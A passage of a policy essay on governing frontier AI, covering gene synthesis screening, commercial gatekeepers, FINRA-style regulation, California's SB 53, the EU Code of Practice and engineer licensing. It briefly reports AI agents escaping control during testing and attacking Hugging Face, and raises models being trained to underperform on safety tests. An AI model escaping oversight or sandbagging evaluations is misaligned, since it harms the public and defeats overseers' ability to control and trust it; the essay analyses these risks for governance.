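Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly sell the parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to follow a common protocol. They compare each ordered gene with a database of dangerous organisms, have an expert examine worrying matches, and check who the customer is. They also keep records and report suspicious orders to the authorities. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

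Two of the consortium's founders, DNA2.0 and Geneart, had earlier proposed a cheaper, weaker scheme in which software would compare orders with a fixed list. A mostly German trade association wanted people to examine the matches, and the consortium's protocol included human review.

The consortium can expel a member that breaks its promise, but the company could still sell DNA. A company that never joins loses even less and saves the cost of the experts' time. Most customers have little reason to prefer a supplier that screens, since screening protects the public and may delay their order.

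Outsiders also can't normally see whether a company screens well. To find out, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval. They reported in 2024 that 36 of the suppliers, including consortium members, had shipped the fragments. The sales were legal. The result suggests that making every supplier join the consortium would not have been enough, because the members' screening was too easy to evade.

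A large funder could put commercial pressure on DNA suppliers that the consortium cannot. In 2024 the US government said researchers with federal grants would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. A supplier that refused to screen would have lost many of its American customers. But in May 2025, before the rule had taken full effect, President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, and the deadline passed without one.

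### What made the threats work

The browser makers had reason to be strict because a false certificate puts their users at risk, and certificate authorities don't pay them to be on the trusted list. Card networks also want to prevent fraud, but they earn money whenever a shop takes a card, so they prefer charging a careless shop to cutting it off. DNA companies have a reputation to protect, but no one else controls their access to customers.

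Some breaches are also easier to detect than others. Anyone can find a faulty certificate in the public logs, whereas a shop's weak security is usually discovered only after a theft. A DNA company that fails to screen an order may never be found out.

Finally, the gatekeeper must be able to carry out its threat. Websites could replace an Entrust certificate with one from another authority, so few of them suffered when Google acted. Certificate authorities also depended on only a few important browsers, and could have survived losing one if there had been hundreds.

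### Possible gatekeepers for AI

Cloud providers are the closest equivalent to browser makers, because many businesses use AI models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's platforms. A provider could ask for the results of the network test before it offers a new model. If the developer had none, the provider could refuse the new model but keep the older ones running for the hospitals and banks that rely on them. Chrome did something similar when it continued to accept Entrust's older certificates.

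The providers' financial ties to developers are a bigger problem. Google builds frontier models itself and, like Amazon, has invested billions in Anthropic. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the company restructured in October 2025, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Google enforced certificate rules while running its own certificate authority, so a conflict of interest does not always prevent enforcement. But Google issued its certificates for free and had far less to lose than a cloud company that turns away its best model. A developer rejected by one platform could also sell through another or directly. If the platforms agreed to reject it, they might be accused of an illegal group boycott.

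**Chip suppliers** could in principle enforce rules even on models that a developer never sells. Nvidia supplies most of the industry, and a developer that could not get Nvidia's next generation of chips would soon fall behind. However, Nvidia cannot normally see what customers do with its chips or take them back, so the penalty would come months after the violation. Nvidia has also invested in developers it might have to penalize, including OpenAI and xAI, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Google would be harder to threaten because it designs its own chips.

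**App stores** have less power over AI companies than over game makers, since people can use a chatbot in a browser and businesses connect to models directly. Apple and Google have also been reluctant to use the power they have. In January 2026 three US senators asked them to remove Grok, xAI's chatbot, after users used it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent, but both stores kept the app.

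Large customers such as banks can often switch to another developer's model, so they can easily carry out a threat to leave. They already ask for certificates. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard that lets each company set its own acceptable level of risk. Microsoft, for example, requires it from some suppliers whose AI systems it puts to sensitive uses. These demands give developers a commercial reason to get certified. But a bank mostly wants to know that a model won't leak its data or give its customers bad advice, so it has much less reason to pay extra for a test of whether the model could break into someone else's network. Insurers might ask for such a test if they had to pay for the damage.

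**Government buyers** have better reasons than private customers to care about harm to the public, and they can demand evidence that a company would not show a private customer. A cloud service generally needs a security authorisation from FedRAMP, a government programme, before US agencies can use it. FedRAMP has prioritised AI assistants since August 2025. It checks how well a service protects government data, but an agency could also make the network test a condition of use.

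A government can also use its buying power to weaken a developer's rules. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. A developer that depends on government contracts cannot assume that the government will always want more caution.

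A public register similar to the certificate logs would make the job easier for all these gatekeepers. Developers could enter each new model before selling it or using it internally, with the date, the tests they had run and the name of whoever checked the results. A cloud provider or an agency could then refuse an unregistered model without having to judge its safety, and outsiders would notice if the provider made an exception for a company it partly owned. Outsiders would still have no easy way to discover a model that a developer used only internally and never registered.

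## Private rules backed by law

Contracts and gatekeepers can't bind a developer that doesn't need them, but a law can. The legislature doesn't have to write the technical rules itself. It can give a private body power over a whole industry, copy a private code into law, or make companies keep promises they wrote themselves. It can also impose a general duty and let companies follow a code to show that they meet it.

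### Power delegated to FINRA

Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934, but the agency could not supervise thousands of small brokers. The Maloney Act of 1938 let brokers form associations to police their own members under the SEC's supervision. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" in case the industry failed to police itself.

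Brokers formed the National Association of Securities Dealers, which became FINRA in 2007 when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Joining was voluntary at first, but members could refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so a broker that stayed out had trouble making money on new shares. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every broker that deals with the public, so a broker facing a fine cannot resign and keep trading. FINRA can still bring a case for two years after a member leaves.

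FINRA drafts its own rules, but most of them need the SEC's approval. The SEC publishes each proposal, takes public comments and must decide within about eight months. It can also amend FINRA's rules without FINRA's consent. A similar body for AI developers could propose a limit of 90 out of 100 practice networks for the network test, but it would have to defend that number to officials who could change it to 60.

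Member firms fund the system through fees based on their income, staff and trading. FINRA's examiners inspect every firm's records and visit risky firms more often. Firms and brokers must hand over documents and testify when FINRA asks, and FINRA can bar anyone who refuses. Anyone FINRA accuses can request a hearing, then appeal to a FINRA council, the SEC and finally a federal court.

FINRA's *Key Statistics* lists 730 new disciplinary actions in 2024. That year FINRA ordered $75.6 million in fines and surrendered profits and $24 million in repayments to customers. It expelled four firms and barred 182 people, down from 246 people barred in 2020. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $74.2 million in fines imposed in 2025. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently from FINRA, found that cases fell 22% in 2025, from 552 to 431 (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). InvestmentNews'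 *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* reports that fines of $1 million or more fell from 15 to ten.

A regulator that keeps the fines it collects may be tempted to impose more of them. FINRA says that it budgets for no income from fines and that fines do not affect anyone's pay. Its board or finance committee must separately approve any use of the money, which is limited to certain purposes, such as new technology, training and investor education.

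FINRA's by-laws require more public members than industry members on the board. Firms elect seven of the industry members: three from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large ones. This stops the largest firms from filling the board, but the government doesn't choose the public members.

Small brokers have long complained that FINRA targets them because they cannot afford to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026). Other critics think FINRA is too lenient. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those were working in the industry again within a year. They could count these cases only because FINRA publishes brokers' records, and no AI body publishes similar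 records on developers.

FINRA also failed to catch Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage was a member and who had sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor. Madoff ran the fraud mainly through an advisory business outside FINRA's authority. The SEC had authority over that business and missed the fraud too, so a purely public regulator might not have done better.

### The challenge from Alpine Securities

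FINRA calls itself a private corporation, for example in its *Brief in Opposition* (2025) to the Supreme Court. Its opponents argue that its powers are unconstitutional. They say that if FINRA is private, it may not use government power without enough government supervision, and if it is really part of the government, the President or another official should have appointed the people who run it.

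Alpine Securities, a broker in Utah, took this argument to court. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine's expulsion for misusing customers' money, partly by charging a new monthly account fee of $5,000, and told it to stop. Alpine appealed within FINRA and also sued. FINRA then decided that Alpine had disobeyed the order to stop, and tried to expel it through a faster procedure.

In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Notice & Comment, a Yale law journal's blog, explains that expulsion would have closed the business, and a later victory at the SEC could not have undone that. The ruling was preliminary, and the court did not decide whether the government must appoint FINRA's officials. Judge Justin Walker, who dissented in part, objected that the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations,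 prosecutions or first rulings, according to the law firm Carlton Fields.

The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025, so FINRA still works much as before. But in July 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), a pro-business legal group, asked the same appeals court to throw out another set of FINRA penalties, according to WLF's *Kielczewski v. SEC* (2026).

In 2020 Congress let a private authority write safety and doping rules for horse racing under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Two years later a federal appeals court struck the law down because the FTC could not change the rules. Congress gave the FTC that power the following month.

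A private AI regulator modeled on FINRA would therefore need a public agency that can change its rules and review its harshest penalties before they take effect. A dangerous model could stay in use for months during such a review. Courts might let the private regulator suspend a model immediately, because a suspension would be easier to reverse than an expulsion.

### Copying a private code into law

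Legislators can also make a private code compulsory by naming it in a law, as American states did with the Boiler Code. Lawyers call this adoption, or incorporation, by reference. Public inspectors and courts enforce the code, so the standards body needs no enforcement power of its own.

When American lawmakers and regulators give a private standard legal force, they usually adopt one particular edition. Hospitals that treat patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, must follow the National Fire Protection Association's Life Safety Code, which covers exits, alarms and sprinklers. The association normally revises the code every three years, but a new edition does not bind these hospitals until a federal agency adopts it. The agency required the 2000 edition until July 2016 and then the 2012 edition, which it still required in 2025.

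An old fire code still gets people out of a burning building, but an old test of whether AI models can break into computer networks may no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. It might block every new model, because all of them could break into its outdated networks. It might also block none, if developers had learned to train their models to do badly on it.

Lawmakers could avoid the delay by adopting whatever edition is current. Accounting works roughly this way. In 2002 Congress authorised the SEC to recognise standards set by a private body. The SEC recognises those of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, so when the board changes a standard, public companies have to follow it without a new vote in Congress. But this gives a private committee the power to change the law, and some state courts have struck down statutes that adopt future editions. The SEC limits the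 board's power by keeping its own authority to set accounting rules.

There is also a conflict over public access to these rules. Many standards bodies earn part of their income from selling their documents, so they have tried to stop people from copying even the ones that have become law. Peter Veeck posted the building codes of two small Texas towns on his website, and the organisation that had written the codes told him to remove them. In 2002 a federal appeals court sided with Veeck. Another appeals court ruled in 2023 that a nonprofit could post standards that federal rules had incorporated. These rulings make the law easier for the public to read, but they may reduce the income that standards bodies use to write it.

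A compulsory network test would make this conflict worse, because people should be able to read the law but the practice networks have to stay secret. A legislature could avoid this by publishing the procedure and the limit and having a government laboratory keep the networks.

A milder form of adoption rewards companies that follow a standard. Under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it found a violation through its own internal review and substantially follows either the latest generative AI risk framework from NIST (the federal standards institute) or another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify.

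### California's law on safety frameworks

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to follow their own rules. They must also explain how they use national and international standards, but they do not have to adopt any. The law's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

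Each of these companies has to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including:

- how it sets and tests thresholds for catastrophic risk;
- which safeguards it uses, and how it decides whether they are good enough for release;
- how it uses outside assessors;
- how it protects unreleased model weights;
- how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use.

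A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Companies also have to summarize for the state their assessments of the catastrophic risk from internal use, and the California Legislature exempted these summaries from public records requests.

A company can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement that the law forbids, or breaks its own framework, according to a California Legislature analysis. Only the state's attorney general can sue. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million. Lawmakers cut it and also excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, according to another Legislature analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers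 weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. OpenAI took in $1 million about every 40 minutes in 2025, so one penalty would hardly matter to it, though a court might find many violations.

The bigger weakness is that the law lets a company choose a promise that is easy to keep. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that breaks into at least 60 of the hundred practice networks, while another promises only to "consider the results of cyber testing" before release. Both then find that their new models break into 80, consider the results and release the models. Only the first developer has broken the law. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to word their promises vaguely.

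Companies can also change their promises without permission, but a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises in a different document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy, so breaking the latter would not automatically break the law.

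There is still a good argument for starting with compulsory transparency. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares SB 53 with a similar law in New York and one in Illinois that will also require yearly outside audits, argues that this is the right first step because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify the companies' claims. The evidence this produces can then inform stricter rules. But vague promises are hard to verify, so a lot depends on how detailed the frameworks should be, a question Ziosi and colleagues leave to those who implement the law.

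Legislators could fix much of this without designing any tests. They could require companies to set a measurable limit for each threshold, and let them weaken a promise only for models they have not yet begun training. A company could still choose a lax limit, but outsiders could compare that limit with its competitors'.

### The first disputes over broken promises

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that its tests had found this model could not. Intelligibberish, a minor website, reported that OpenAI admitted the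 framework's wording was "ambiguous" (*OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Whoever was right, the dispute shows that a company can benefit from its own unclear drafting. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and they could treat safety frameworks the same way, but they tend to be more cautious when the state seeks a penalty. As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53.

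California took a different legal route after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026).

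The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing models in secure, closely monitored environments while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

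These older laws have some advantages for the state. Unfair competition law covers misleading assurances that never appeared in a safety framework, and under nuisance law a judge can order a company to remove a danger. The older laws can also help private groups, which cannot sue under SB 53. In November four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, asked a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law, in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private plaintiffs must show they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups whose main concern is a future catastrophe.

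Other states also have deception laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 over ChatGPT, partly under a law with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can get an order against the company and seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2011 to settle charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

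A company that advertised its signature on the White House accord but never hired an auditor could in principle face a similar case. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and someone who uses a chatbot to edit letters may not care whether anyone audits its developer. The FTC would also have to be willing to bring the case. In December 2025 it cancelled its own order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after the White House told it to review orders that might burden AI innovation. Deception law also shares SB 53's main weakness, because it gives companies a reason to promise less.

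### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whether or not they have promised to. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet this requirement. The European Commission chose the experts who led the drafting, according to their statement on a Future of Life Institute website, so the Code is less of an industry product than FINRA's rules are.

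The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list either. An earlier Commission list had 28 names, but eight lesser-known organisations have since disappeared from it and one has joined.

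Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to show that it obeys the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. A company that has not signed must report what it does instead and explain why this is enough, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi adds that signatories can expect smaller fines.

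The Code still leaves some room for easy promises, because under its safety chapter each company writes its own framework and decides how much risk to accept. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that this discretion, along with industry's role in setting standards, could weaken the Act's limits on AI agents. But each company must give its framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If a developer promised only to "consider" its network tests, the AI Office could argue that this did not reduce the risk enough to satisfy the Act.

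The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years. Signatories do not have to accept a new version and can withdraw at any time. A company that withdraws loses the benefits of signing but still has to obey the Act.

According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million.

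The attacks by escaped AI agents could be the first big test of these powers. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the attacks, even though both companies had signed the Code. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the answers in early December and that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

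Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these cases, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during testing. People who spoke to Bloomberg said the Commission might still treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk. If the exemption covers the escapes, the EU could have trouble imposing the network test on a model before its developer's own staff start using it. SB 53 covers internal use but lets each company decide what to do about it.

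### Who writes, changes and enforces the rules

| Route | Who writes the rule | Who can change it | Who punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated power (FINRA) | FINRA | FINRA with the SEC's approval, or the SEC alone | FINRA, with appeals to the SEC and the courts |
| Adoption by reference | A private standards committee | The committee revises it, and lawmakers or an agency usually decide whether to adopt the revision | Public agencies and courts |
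| A company's own promise (SB 53) | Each developer | That developer, without permission | California's attorney general, through the courts |
| EU Code of Practice | Experts whom the Commission appointed | The AI Office can start an update, and each signatory decides whether to sign it | The Commission, for breaches of the AI Act |

SB 53 is the only one of the four that doesn't let a public authority reject a weak rule. It is also the quickest to adapt, since a developer can update its framework as soon as it discovers a new danger. An SEC-style review could take eight months, and a new edition of an adopted code could take years.

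In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they signed a similar framework such as the EU Code (OpenAI, 2025). This would have spared companies following two sets of rules. But California would have relied on a text it could not change, and on European officials to notice a breach.

A legislature could also combine the routes. Developers could draft the network test through a common body, a public agency could approve or amend it, and a law like SB 53 could require every large developer to include the test in its framework. Companies could promise more than the test required, but not less. The agency could pay its technical staff from fees on developers, much as FINRA charges brokers.

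## Professional bodies and the duties of individual engineers

The rules described so far mostly bind companies, whereas professional bodies bind individuals.

In Texas, for example, an engineering licence requires an approved degree and passing two exams, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. The board sets rules of conduct, investigates complaints, and can fine engineers or suspend or revoke their licences. An engineer who loses a licence can no longer practise in the areas the law covers.

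A voluntary society such as ASHRAE can also write a code and hear complaints, but a member it expels can keep working. The main American societies for computing professionals are all voluntary.

### The New London school explosion

On 18 March 1937, a natural gas explosion at a school in New London, Texas, killed nearly 300 pupils and teachers. HISTORY.com's *Natural gas explosion kills nearly 300 at Texas school* (2009) reports that the school had been paying about $300 a month for gas until officials decided to save money by tapping an oil company's line. A connection leaked, and nobody noticed because natural gas has no smell.

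Many Texans thought poor engineering was partly to blame and demanded a licensing law, according to SNAC's *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*, an archival record. The governor signed one on 28 May, ten weeks after the explosion. Texas was late, since 40 states already licensed some or all engineers, according to ASCE Texas Section's *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*. California had begun doing so after the St. Francis Dam failed in 1928, killing about 400 people.

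Licensing alone probably would not have saved the school, since school officials decided to tap the line. Texas also passed a law that made gas companies add a bad smell to their gas. *New London School Explosion*, a Texas history handbook entry, calls this law the most important result of the disaster. It worked even if everyone who handled the pipes was incompetent.

The licensing law also had large gaps. Texas didn't require exams until 1992. In 1965 the legislature exempted employees of private industry, after companies complained that the licence was unnecessarily restrictive. An AI licensing law with the same exemption might cover independent consultants but not OpenAI's employees.

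### When an engineer can overrule an employer

The National Society of Professional Engineers' code requires engineers to put public safety first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement and this endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". Engineers must normally keep their employers' secrets, except where the code authorises disclosure. Membership of the society is voluntary, but state boards impose similar duties on the engineers they license.

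The duty is effective because many construction projects cannot go ahead until a licensed engineer has sealed the plans. An employer can fire an engineer who refuses, but must then find another willing to risk their licence by sealing the same plans.

Licensing boards sometimes revoke engineers' licences. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. A steel company had proposed a change that doubled the load on some of the connections, and the engineers had approved it without doing the calculation that would have revealed the danger. Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers. The engineers argued that the steel company customarily designed such connections, but a court held that the engineer who seals the plans is responsible for them.

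### The ACM and IEEE codes

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has about 100,000 members. Its 2018 code requires them to take "extraordinary" care to find and reduce risks in machine learning systems, according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members should keep reassessing them while the system is in use, or not deploy it. Members should also report signs of danger, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. AAAI, a society for AI researchers, has adapted the code for its own members.

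The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is several times larger. Its members agree to put public safety first, to "disclose promptly" anything that might endanger the public, and to help people understand what intelligent systems can do. A member who saw a new model break into 80 of the 100 practice networks in the hypothetical test would seem to have a duty to tell someone outside the team.

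Neither society can do much to punish a member who keeps quiet. According to SIGCHI, the ACM's group for human–computer interaction, the ACM can ban people from its events and from publishing in or reviewing for its journals. Such a ban could badly damage an academic career but might have little effect on an engineer at an AI developer.

The ACM also receives few complaints under its code of ethics, five to ten a year according to its magazine, Communications of the ACM. Two to five of these fall within the code's scope and have enough evidence to investigate. Complaints about plagiarism and other publishing issues are far more common, at about 100 a year. The ACM usually discloses the outcome only to those who need to know. It considered disclosing more, but a law firm warned of a significant risk that people the ACM named would sue for defamation.

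Volunteers on the ACM's ethics committee investigate the complaints. Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* lists a budget of zero for this work in 2023–24 and $5,000 for exploring the code's role in AI ethics. The ACM says it spends significant sums on enforcing all its policies, so the money presumably comes from elsewhere.

IEEE can suspend or expel members. In 2023 it suspended a senior member for five years for breaking a clause in its code on how members treat other people, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* (2023). But IEEE's *What to Know Before Submitting a Report* rules out complaints about members' employers and about "potential, hypothetical, or future issues". Most worries about frontier AI concern future harm from an employer's product, so a complaint based on one would probably fail on both grounds.

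IEEE once did more than it does today for members who raised safety concerns. In 1972 San Francisco's new rail system, BART, fired three engineers who had warned that its automatic train control was unsafe. IEEE filed a legal brief supporting them, and they settled out of court, as IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics* recounts. In 1977 IEEE's board wanted only to discipline members who broke its ethics code, while its American branch also wanted to support those who risked their jobs to uphold it. A committee formed the following year was given both tasks. Today IEEE advises members who need help with their employers to hire a lawyer or "consult their employers".

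Licensing boards don't necessarily punish more people. APEGA, which licenses engineers in Alberta, Canada, completed only four disciplinary hearings in 2025. But all four ended in findings against the engineer, and APEGA publishes its decisions, so other engineers can see the consequences of breaking the rules.

### IEEE 7000

Codes of ethics contain little guidance for an engineer's everyday work. IEEE 7000, a standard published in 2021, gives design teams a procedure for dealing with ethical concerns while they develop a system.

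The team describes how people will use the system and lists everyone it could affect. The team works out which of those people's values are at stake, ranks those values, and turns them into requirements that engineers can build and test. Then it looks for ways the system could fail to meet each requirement, designs the system to prevent those failures, and records its decisions.

A team building an AI coding agent might realise that the agent could break into computers and harm their owners. The value at stake is the security of the owners' property, so the team might require that the agent never connect to a machine outside a list the customer has approved. A tester can check this requirement but can't check a general duty to avoid harm.

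Engineers who follow the procedure can point out in a design meeting that the team has skipped a step, which is easier than accusing colleagues of being unethical. But the company still decides how to rank the values and could put a fast release above the safety of strangers' computers. IEEE doesn't require its members to use the standard.

### Whether codes change decisions

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) presented 63 students and 105 professional developers with 11 dilemmas based on real cases. All imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half were told that the company had strong ethical standards. The rest were told that it followed the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students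 or professionals.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars polluted less whenever their software detected an inspection. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics, 21 were willing to write software that cheats a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it. This is worrying for AI, where developers could cheat safety tests similarly.

None of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the software. Real cases may teach people more than general principles, but students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

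Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Codes of ethics in IT*. They surveyed 225 IT students and professionals and showed some of them a multimedia version of the ACM code, which had no measurable effect on their answers.

Both experiments used hypothetical choices, and the 2018 study was small enough to miss a change of ten percentage points. Results in other fields are mixed, and McNamara and colleagues cite several studies in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code. More importantly, participants in the two experiments only read or watched something once and faced no penalty. The experiments are good evidence that handing developers a code achieves little, but they do not show what developers would do if they could lose a licence.

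Many developers will apparently do what they are told if there is no penalty for it. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 developers in which 74% said they would build a feature that restricted people's freedoms. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

### The case for licensing, and the objections

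A licence would give AI engineers a personal reason to refuse to sign misleading test reports. Suppose a manager wants to run a network test three times and report only the best result. An unlicensed engineer who objects is easy to replace, but a licensed one can answer that signing the report could end their career, and any qualified replacement can say the same. Licensing might have helped at OpenAI, where executives reportedly dismissed employees' security concerns before the attack on Hugging Face.

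A licence would not stop a company from firing an engineer who refuses, so engineers would still need legal protection. A whistleblower law could provide that protection without licensing anyone, but it would not require their colleagues to speak up.

The most serious objection is that nobody has settled what a competent AI safety engineer should know. Missouri could discipline the hotel engineers because they had skipped a calculation that any competent engineer would have done, but no agreed calculation shows whether a frontier model is safe. The ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999, partly because it thought the field's knowledge was too immature for a licence to guarantee competence. An American licensing exam for software engineers, introduced in 2013, attracted only 81 candidates before its organisers decided to drop it.

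This is a good argument against testing everyone who trains a model, but a weaker one against rules on honesty, because a board can punish someone who hides two failed tests without having a complete science of AI safety.

Licensing would also exclude capable self-taught researchers if it required a degree. Established practitioners could use the rules to limit competition, as engineers once did by banning competitive bidding. Developers might move their work to a country that requires no licence.

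It can also be unclear who in a large team is responsible. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) points out that some ethical decisions, such as whether to build a product, belong to the company and not to its software engineers. Punishing a junior engineer for an executive's decision would be unfair and would probably prevent little. In construction, the engineer who seals the plans takes responsibility for other people's work, which solves part of this problem. An AI developer could likewise name one person to sign each safety report, but that person would need the authority to delay a release.

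AI complicates the duties of individual engineers because it increasingly does the work itself. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that licensing systems cannot express what a credential means when the signer did not do the work. It suggests issuing narrower credentials for particular AI-assisted tasks or making the signer strictly liable for whatever the AI produced. Engineers already sign for calculations done by software and by junior colleagues, but a signature gives little assurance if the signer can't check the work, and strict liability would not make them able to check it.

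### Making evaluation a profession

These objections are weaker for the people who evaluate AI models than for those who build them, because there are fewer evaluators and they produce reports that someone can sign. Recent proposals mostly focus on evaluators.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) recommends a multi-level accreditation programme for evaluators. The lowest level would cover basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and evaluators could add specialties. It also recommends legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, because some fear that companies will suspend their accounts or sue them under the terms of service. Evaluators would get this protection only if they followed established good practice, which would give them a reason to accept professional rules.

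*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), from November, proposes a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential. It would resemble the AI governance certificate from IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, and could be specialised by sector or region. An accrediting body would check the organisation that issued it. Neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying evaluators exist yet.

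Britain has gone furthest towards creating professional bodies for AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that 12,500 people work in AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. Some already hold certificates, but none of the issuers are accredited by the national accreditation service, and the certificates' quality is hard to judge. The government also considered certifying assurance methods or accrediting firms, but decided the market wasn't mature enough for either. It thought setting up a regulated professional body immediately might be premature too, and chose to start with a code of ethics and a list of the skills that assurance workers need.

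A consortium led by BCS, the British computing society, began this work in June 2026. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* says the consortium will run for an initial year and will also map what information evaluators need from the companies they check. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes these tasks as groundwork for a future certification scheme. The code of ethics will be voluntary, and the experiments on developers suggest it will have little effect until evaluators face consequences for breaking it.

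Six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors by 31 December, but those auditors will start without a recognised professional qualification. Even when one exists, companies could ignore it unless a law or a large customer required it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that governments buying AI could require auditing organisations to be accredited. Governments could also require a certified evaluator to sign each report, and refuse reports from anyone who had lost the certificate for hiding a failed test.

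## Inspections and audits

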